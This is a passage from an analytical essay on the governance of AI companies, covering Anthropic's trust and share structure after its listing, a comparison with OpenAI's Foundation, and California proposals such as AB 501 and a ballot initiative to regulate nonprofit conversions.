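Outsiders have long doubted that the trust could survive a conflict with stockholders. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an earlier critique, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, and that Anthropic had published too little for anyone to be sure how. The charter in force before the listing offered some reassurance, because converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several classes of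 stockholders. But the separate trust agreement was still unpublished in early October, and loops presumed that it let some large majority of stockholders dissolve the trust.

### What the stock-market listing changed

The listing gave Anthropic's seven co-founders a majority of the general shareholder vote. A company they own holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of that vote no matter how much stock Anthropic issues, enough to fill the three board seats that the trust does not control. Members of the public buy Class A shares, which split the remaining 49.9%. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic warned these buyers they generally cannot affect the result of a vote "regardless of how they vote." Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which, unlike OpenAI's Class N stock, have no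 vote except where the law requires one.

If a majority of the founders cannot agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. The founders' share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust should gain influence as the founders leave.

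Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. This status exempts it from having an independent nominating and governance committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL. The trustees must notify the same committee before they appoint a new trustee.

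Employees other than the founders hold Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in September that a special class of employee stock would break ties on some corporate issues. After reading the full filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. If so, the trust is well protected against outside investors but much less protected against insiders.

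### The two companies side by side

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the mission duty | Charity law for the Foundation; PBC law, the company's charter and the agreements with the states for OpenAI Group | PBC law and the company's charter |
| Who appoints directors | The Foundation appoints all of them | The trust elects four of seven; the founders' share decides the other three |
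| Overlap between overseers and company directors | Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors sat on both boards by December 2026 | No trustee sat on the company's board in October 2026 |
| Who can enforce the mission | The two attorneys general; the Foundation, by replacing directors; stockholders with 2% of the shares | The trust, by replacing its directors; stockholders with 2% or $2 million of shares, whichever is less |
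| What the public is owed if the company drops the mission | The Foundation's stake and warrant remain charitable assets | Nothing |
| How the arrangement can change | A new mission needs the Foundation's approval and 21 days' notice to California | PBC law requires no special vote to drop the mission; founders and employees together can overrule the trust |

OpenAI is subject to stronger outside enforcement. California and Delaware can go to court over the Foundation's conduct and assets, while no public official has a comparable role at Anthropic. Anthropic's trust probably could not sue under the PBC statute by itself, because its one share is far below 2% of the stock and has no economic value. PBC law also lets Anthropic's directors consider profit in safety and security decisions, which OpenAI's directors cannot do.

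Anthropic separates its overseers from its directors more cleanly than OpenAI does. Its trustees do not supervise themselves, and the trust, unlike the OpenAI Foundation, owns nothing that would lose value if the trustees insisted on a costly delay.

The difference in money is smaller than it appears in the table. Anthropic has put about 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the 20 November price, into a Public Benefit Fund. Each co-founder holds about 240 million shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which comes to roughly $120 billion for all seven. Together, the fund and the pledges are worth about as much as the OpenAI Foundation's equity in September, which was nearly $200 billion. But PBC law did not require any of these gifts, and pledged shares do not become charitable assets until the founder gives them away.

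### Two critical assessments

Goldblatt's *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* argues that OpenAI used the PBC form backwards. Delaware designed it for businesses that start with profit and want to add a public purpose, but OpenAI started with a mission and used the form to legitimize profit. Goldblatt says three parts of the law therefore work badly. The law protects directors when they balance profit against other interests, which is meant to help a board that sacrifices some profit, but here it helps a board that sacrifices some of the mission. Delaware also lets companies free their directors from paying damages for careless decisions, including the decisions that a mission-controlled company most needs to police. Finally, OpenAI's mission is so broad that a court has no benchmark for judging whether the directors balanced it properly.

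The statute's text largely supports the first two points. It protects an informed and disinterested decision regardless of which interest benefits, and a director with no conflict of interest is not disloyal for failing to balance interests unless the charter says so. However, the mission-only rule means OpenAI's directors do not balance interests in safety and security decisions, so a director who put profit first in one would have a weak claim to the protection for balancing. Goldblatt's argument is therefore most persuasive for other decisions. The third problem has little to do with using the form backwards, because Anthropic's mission is just as broad.

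Goldblatt also compares how the companies behaved in February 2026, when Anthropic resisted demands from the Department of Defense at great commercial risk. OpenAI, which had the more elaborate structure, did not visibly resist. Goldblatt attributes the difference to the conviction of Anthropic's leader, not to corporate form. The episode is good evidence that an elaborate structure is not enough, but only weak evidence that structure does not matter, since it involves two companies and one dispute, and a company's structure affects who leads it and how much risk they can take. In its filing, Anthropic makes a related case for founder control, calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." But if Goldblatt is right, the mission is most at risk when the founders leave.

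*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, compares OpenAI and Anthropic with Google's parent, Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation. Lévesque concludes that all three resolve any tension between mission and money "in favor of financial interest." AI is so expensive to build and run that companies must keep raising money, so they have only a weak incentive to put humanity first when that would hurt the business.

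Anthropic's finances support this account of the pressure. It expected to net about $117 billion from the listing and a simultaneous private share sale, but it has committed to spend roughly $900 billion, with about $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026. Several suppliers own stock without general voting rights, but supplier contracts also determine when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it does not pay rent. Suppliers could use these contracts to pressure Anthropic no matter who elects its board, though Zinner notes that the contracts alone do not show that any supplier has done so.

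Financial pressure does not prove Lévesque's sweeping conclusion that money always wins. Anthropic's resistance to the Defense Department is a counterexample, and so is Kolter's testimony that OpenAI did not resist its safety committee's requests for delay. These cases do not settle the matter, because a company that accepts a delay or loses a customer might still choose money when more is at stake. Anthropic's position on slowing down fits Lévesque's view better. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic accepts outside evaluators inside the company in its registration statement, but treats other measures to slow AI development as useful only if the whole industry adopts them.

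The companies argue that commercial success serves the mission, as OpenAI did in its 2025 letter to California. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic warns in its filing that the business will lose to rivals unless its AI can help build better AI. If the companies are right, a profitable decision is not evidence that they have abandoned the mission. Better evidence would be what they chose when the most profitable option was clearly bad for the mission, but outsiders rarely learn which options a board rejected.

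## Proposals for stronger conversion rules

Many states have special statutes for the conversion of nonprofit hospitals and health insurers, but a charity that develops technology falls under general charity law. Legislatures passed the special statutes mostly in response to the health conversions of the 1990s, when few people expected a research charity to control a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

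### The health-care model

Under California's Corporations Code, a nonprofit that runs a health facility needs the attorney general's written consent before it transfers a material amount of its assets to a for-profit buyer. The attorney general must hold a public meeting in the county where the facility operates, and can hire outside experts to value the assets, before deciding whether to consent, refuse, or consent with conditions. The statute lists factors to consider, including whether the charity will receive fair market value, whether insiders stand to gain, and how the deal would affect local care.

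The general rules are looser, as the Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-032* (2026) explains. Most charities must notify the state's Department of Justice, or in some cases get its consent, before they close, merge or transfer substantially all their assets. The department may seek an independent appraisal, but it doesn't have to hold a hearing or publish the findings.

Extending the health rules to technology charities would give the state more power in negotiations with a lab that wants to convert. OpenAI needed only a promise that the attorneys general would not object, whereas the health rules would have required their explicit approval after a public meeting. The two offices might well have accepted a similar deal after their long review, but the public would have had a better chance of learning how they judged the price. The nonprofits that petitioned California in April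 2025 put OpenAI's charitable assets at up to $300 billion, according to the Economic Security Project's *Over 50 Organizations Call on CA AG Rob Bonta* (2025). Six months later, OpenAI valued the charity's stake at about $130 billion. Without a published appraisal, nobody outside the negotiations can say how much of the gap was exaggeration and how much was a loss to the charity.

The health model fits OpenAI imperfectly. Appraisers can compare a hospital with other hospitals, but they have no comparable sales for a claim on profits above a secret cap. That claim was also meant to benefit everyone, rather than a local community whose residents can tell a hearing what would happen if the emergency room closed.

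### AB 501: a ban

California's legislature briefly considered a much blunter rule. Assemblymember Diane Papan introduced AB 501 in February 2025 as a minor bill about who must sign a nonprofit's founding papers. On 24 March she replaced the text with a ban on certain conversions. CalMatters' *AB 501* (2026) reproduces the official summary of each version.

The March text covered any "startup venture capital nonprofit," a charitable corporation that met several tests, including combined revenue of at least $100 million in any five-year period. It barred such a charity from transferring assets with a total market value above $100 million to an acquiring entity in a single transaction. It also barred conversion into a PBC, a business corporation or any other wholly or partly for-profit form, and required the attorney general to enforce both bans. The summary includes no exception for a sale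 at a fair price, so the bill went well beyond the existing fair-value rule.

Papan removed the ban ten days later, on 3 April, by amending the bill again so that it dealt only with liens on aircraft. In counties without a newspaper, the new text would require anyone auctioning a plane over an unpaid bill to post notice in five public places instead of three. Bloomberg Law's *California Bill to Block OpenAI's For-Profit Move Gutted* (2025) reported that the change came without announcement. The legislative history in LegiScan's *CA AB501* (2026) lists the amendments as the author's own but gives no reason for them.

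The AI critic Gary Marcus had signed a petition for the bill, as had the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun. In *Bill that would have blocked OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit*, Marcus wrote that Papan's office had confirmed the change. He also passed on what he labeled a rumor, without offering evidence, that Altman had called Papan shortly before the change. The bill's subject changed once more, and it became law in September 2026 as a measure against fraudulent liens.

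The ban targeted the last step of the route critics fear, in which a valuable charity hands its business to investors. It would probably have stopped OpenAI's December 2024 plan. Its effect on the October 2025 deal is much less certain, because the charity kept its legal form and only its subsidiary became a PBC. The state could have argued that the charity transferred more than $100 million when it gave up its claim to profits above the caps. OpenAI could have replied that the charity had exchanged one interest in its own subsidiary for another, and that there was no acquirer.

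The bill might have mattered more to a future lab at an earlier stage. If the lab's for-profit arm counted as an acquiring entity, a charity that had already passed the revenue threshold could not have moved more than $100 million of technology into it. That would have kept outside investors from gaining the interests that later make a conversion hard to refuse.

But a ban on large transfers would also block deals that serve the charity's purpose. A medical charity that develops a drug worth $150 million may help more patients by selling it to a company that can manufacture it and spending the proceeds on research. A lab that can't raise capital may fall behind companies with no charitable mission, as OpenAI warned California in 2025. Allowing large transfers with a court's approval would answer much of this objection.

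### Initiative 25-0032: a permanent regulator

The most detailed proposal was a California ballot initiative that Poornima Ramarao filed on 1 December 2025. Her son, Suchir Balaji, had worked at OpenAI and died in November 2024. Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence* reports that she filed the initiative with the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity.

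The first version of the initiative was retroactive. It would have let a new board reverse conversions made on or after 1 January 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *California Oversight of Nonprofit Scientific and Technological Research Organizations Initiative (2026)*. The initiative covered research nonprofits with more than $1 billion in assets. The board would have had seven to nine members, including a Nobel laureate and up to two former employees of an organization it supervised.

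The amended *California Charitable Assets Protection Act* (Ramarao, 2026), submitted on 5 January, dropped the power to reverse conversions. It gave the board seven members. The governor and the attorney general would each appoint two, and the secretary of state, controller and treasurer would each appoint one, normally from a list kept by an expert committee.

The amended text still applied to OpenAI. It defined a conversion to include any structure in which a charity keeps control over a for-profit company or PBC, and it gave every "conversion agreement" with the attorney general the force of law. These agreements included any memorandum of understanding made in connection with a conversion, so OpenAI's 2025 commitments to California would have become statutory duties. Changing them would have required the attorney general's written consent and approval by both the board and a court, after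 at least 60 days' public notice.

The table compares other parts of the initiative with the conditions OpenAI had already accepted.

| | Conditions of October 2025 | Initiative as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Directors of the charity | At least two must sit outside the company's board within a year | Three-quarters must be independent; at most one may sit on both boards |
| Giving up control rights | 21 days' notice to California's attorney general | Court approval, after 90 days' notice to the board and attorney general |
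| Large transactions | The Foundation must approve a sale of material assets | 90 days' notice before a change of control, a merger, or a sale or license of charitable assets above $50 million |
| Who can go to court | The two attorneys general | Also any California resident, donor, current or former employee, related organization, or person the mission would benefit |

The rule on directors would have changed OpenAI most. It would have required nine of the Foundation's 11 directors to be independent (three-quarters, rounded up), but only two sat outside the company's board in December 2026. Directors who left the company's board would not have counted as independent for three years, so the Foundation would have needed at least seven new directors or a much larger board. Ramarao's draft also contradicts itself, because it lets one independent director serve on both boards but excludes anyone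 on the company's board from its definition of an independent director.

The right to sue would have addressed a weakness of charity law, which leaves enforcement mostly to officials. Since OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, anyone could have qualified as a plaintiff. Plaintiffs would have had to give the state 60 days' notice, and they could not have proceeded while the state was diligently pursuing the same violations. Winning plaintiffs would have kept 25% to 50% of any penalties or other money recovered. That share would have encouraged lawyers to take strong cases, but also to threaten weak ones in the hope of a settlement.

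Breaking a conversion agreement would have carried a penalty of up to $5 million per violation, or 0.001% of OpenAI's $500 billion valuation at closing. A much larger "Charitable Asset Recapture Fee" would also have applied to an uncured material breach, or to giving up control rights without a court's approval. The fee would have equaled the market value of all the charitable assets or of the charity's equity and control rights, whichever was greater, unless the agreement set a higher sum. OpenAI's minimum fee would have been close to $200 billion, payable into a state fund for purposes consistent with the original mission.

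A fee of that size might deter a company from abandoning its charity, but the text made the charity liable as well as the company. A breach might therefore have moved money from one charitable fund to another while the investors who gained from the breach paid nothing. The fee also depended on the company agreeing to it as a condition of the state's approval. OpenAI already had that approval, so California had little left to offer in exchange for its agreement.

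Another clause could have weakened the safety oversight that the attorneys general had secured. The charity would have had to give the board 60 days' notice before "exercising or waiving any veto, consent, or approval right." Read literally, this would have made OpenAI's safety committee wait two months before blocking a dangerous release. The board could have issued its own emergency order, but the order would have expired after ten days unless a court extended it.

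Beyond regulating conversions, the initiative would have required a covered company developing advanced AI to get the board's permission before materially expanding its systems' capabilities. The board would normally have had 90 days to decide. The requirement would have applied to OpenAI because of its charitable origins, but not to Anthropic or Google, whose models may be just as dangerous. Such a rule would fit better in a general AI safety law.

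The initiative would have changed how the charity supervised OpenAI after the restructuring, but not the terms of the exchange. The caps would still have been gone, and the charity would still have held 26%. A future lab would have known in advance that the state would insist on an independent board, and that the lab could not quietly renegotiate its promises once it became powerful.

The amended text dropped the $1 billion threshold, which made it much broader. It applied to charities that had engaged in "research, development, technology creation, or similar activities," and it counted even a right to attend board meetings as control. A private university that spins out a biotech company and keeps an observer's seat might have needed annual certification from the board. Some universities would have licensed less of their research or given up the seat. This breadth is the best objection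 to the measure, and restoring the threshold could largely fix it.

The Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that the measure would cost the state millions to tens of millions of dollars a year, and possibly as much as the low hundreds of millions. New fees and penalties would generally cover these costs. The office also cautioned that some provisions might not be allowed under the state or federal constitution, but it did not specify which. The recapture fee and the application to past conversions seem the most likely to be challenged. Under Ramarao's text, if a court struck down the application to past conversions, the rules would still bind later ones.

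The initiative never reached the ballot. The California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2026) gave Ramarao until 3 August to submit 546,651 signatures. On 14 August the state's elections office announced that the petition had failed because it had too few signatures (Hackeling, 2026, *Initiative*). At California's 2024 average of $15.08 per required signature, a successful drive would have cost about $8.2 million. The campaign had asked Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and other wealthy people for money in an open letter. Its failure is therefore weak evidence of what Californians thought of the idea.

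A related initiative by Alexander Oldham would have covered AI companies because of their public-benefit promises, whether or not they had converted. The official summary in Ballotpedia's *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)* describes the initiative's targets as nonprofits and public benefit corporations incorporated "under California law." That wording would have excluded both OpenAI and Anthropic, which are Delaware corporations. Oldham withdrew the initiative in February 2026.

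### Conditions that need no new agency

Attorneys general can demand a great deal under their existing powers. In February 2025, when OpenAI still planned to end the charity's control, Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz of UCLA's law school set out what the charity should receive in return. Their Bloomberg Law article, *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025), first argued that OpenAI probably had no legal grounds to change its purpose. The only arguable ground, they said, was impracticability, and investors' dislike of nonprofit constraints would not prove it, because the charity exists to protect humanity, not to win the race to AGI.

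If the charity gave up control anyway, Chan Loui and Horwitz wanted three conditions. The charity should get fair market value, including compensation for the lost control and a share of future gains, with enough liquid assets to operate. More than half its directors should have no economic interest in OpenAI or its partners. Its new work should include monitoring, evaluating and reporting on AI companies, including OpenAI.

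These conditions apply at conversion, when founders and investors most want to close a deal and the state has the most leverage. The second condition would have improved OpenAI's outcome even though the charity kept control, because six of the Foundation's 11 directors would have needed to be free of financial ties, a much stricter test than the states applied. The rule would need a minimum threshold so that it doesn't exclude directors who own shares in Microsoft, an OpenAI partner, only through a broad index fund.

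The monitoring condition is weaker than the veto the charity kept, because a watchdog can only publish a critical report, while OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release. A charity could have both, however, and one with its own evaluators would be better placed to decide when to use its veto.

### Payout and diversification

Congress could adopt a payout rule that applies after a conversion. Any charity whose wealth comes mainly from one company it controls would have to pay out roughly 5% of its assets a year, as private foundations already must. The rule would not have changed the terms of OpenAI's restructuring, but a founder could no longer expect to keep a huge charity attached to the company as a shareholder that gives little away.

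The drawback is that the Foundation would have to sell stock to pay. If it sold 5% of its remaining shares every year, its 26% stake would fall to about 16% after ten years, even without dilution. Holders of about 79% of the other shares could then remove a director against its wishes, compared with about 90% now. Lawmakers who wanted both a payout and a strong charity would first need to stop other shareholders from removing directors without the Foundation's consent.

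Diversification raises the same problem, but the case for it is stronger because it would reduce the charity's financial interest in speed. A safety committee can more easily order a costly delay if the charity's wealth does not depend on the company's share price. One model is the federal rule that generally limits a private foundation and its insiders together to 20% of a company's voting stock. Applied strictly, that limit would prevent a charity from controlling a lab, so a rule for labs should limit the charity's economic share but not its voting control. The charity would give up some of the gains if the company kept growing, and it could sell only gradually while the company remained private.

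### Disclosure

Disclosure rules are cheaper and carry little risk of driving labs to other states. In support of their coalition's request to the Securities and Exchange Commission, Aguilar and Bracy point out that the company's articles do not define the "safety and security decisions" the Foundation has authority over, so investors cannot tell when their interests will not be considered. Meanwhile, the commission has proposed requiring less disclosure for the most highly valued listings.

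Not For Private Gain proposed eight topics for OpenAI's first annual report on its mission. They include what counts as a safety and security decision, when the safety committee has used its powers, how directors handle their dual loyalties, and whether the committee's contractual rights would survive a stock market listing. The answers would help the attorneys general enforce the existing conditions, and OpenAI could provide most of the answers without revealing anything about its technology. None of the topics covers the price the charity accepted. In a future conversion, the most useful disclosure would be the caps on investors' returns and the appraisal, published before the state decides, while objections could still affect the deal.

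Disclosure alone cannot make a company act on its mission. In part of the AI Now report, Lévesque discusses ways to enforce AI companies' missions. If market pressure matters more than legal form, as Lévesque argues, rules about conversion will have less effect than rules that apply to every developer, including those that were never charities.

### Would founders avoid charities altogether?

Every rule that makes it harder to convert to a for-profit gives founders a reason not to start a charity. Moving to another state would not easily avoid such rules, because California also supervises many out-of-state charities, and Ramarao's initiative would have charged the recapture fee to companies that left the state and stopped complying. Starting as a PBC, as Anthropic did, is much easier and would avoid all the conversion rules discussed here.

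If strict conversion rules kept sincere founders from forming charities, that would be a real loss. But the rules also give researchers more reason to accept a lower salary at a charity, and donors more reason to fund it instead of a company, because its founders cannot later negotiate away its promise. The founders most likely to be deterred are those who want to keep the option of leaving the charitable form, and they can be open about that by forming a company from the start.
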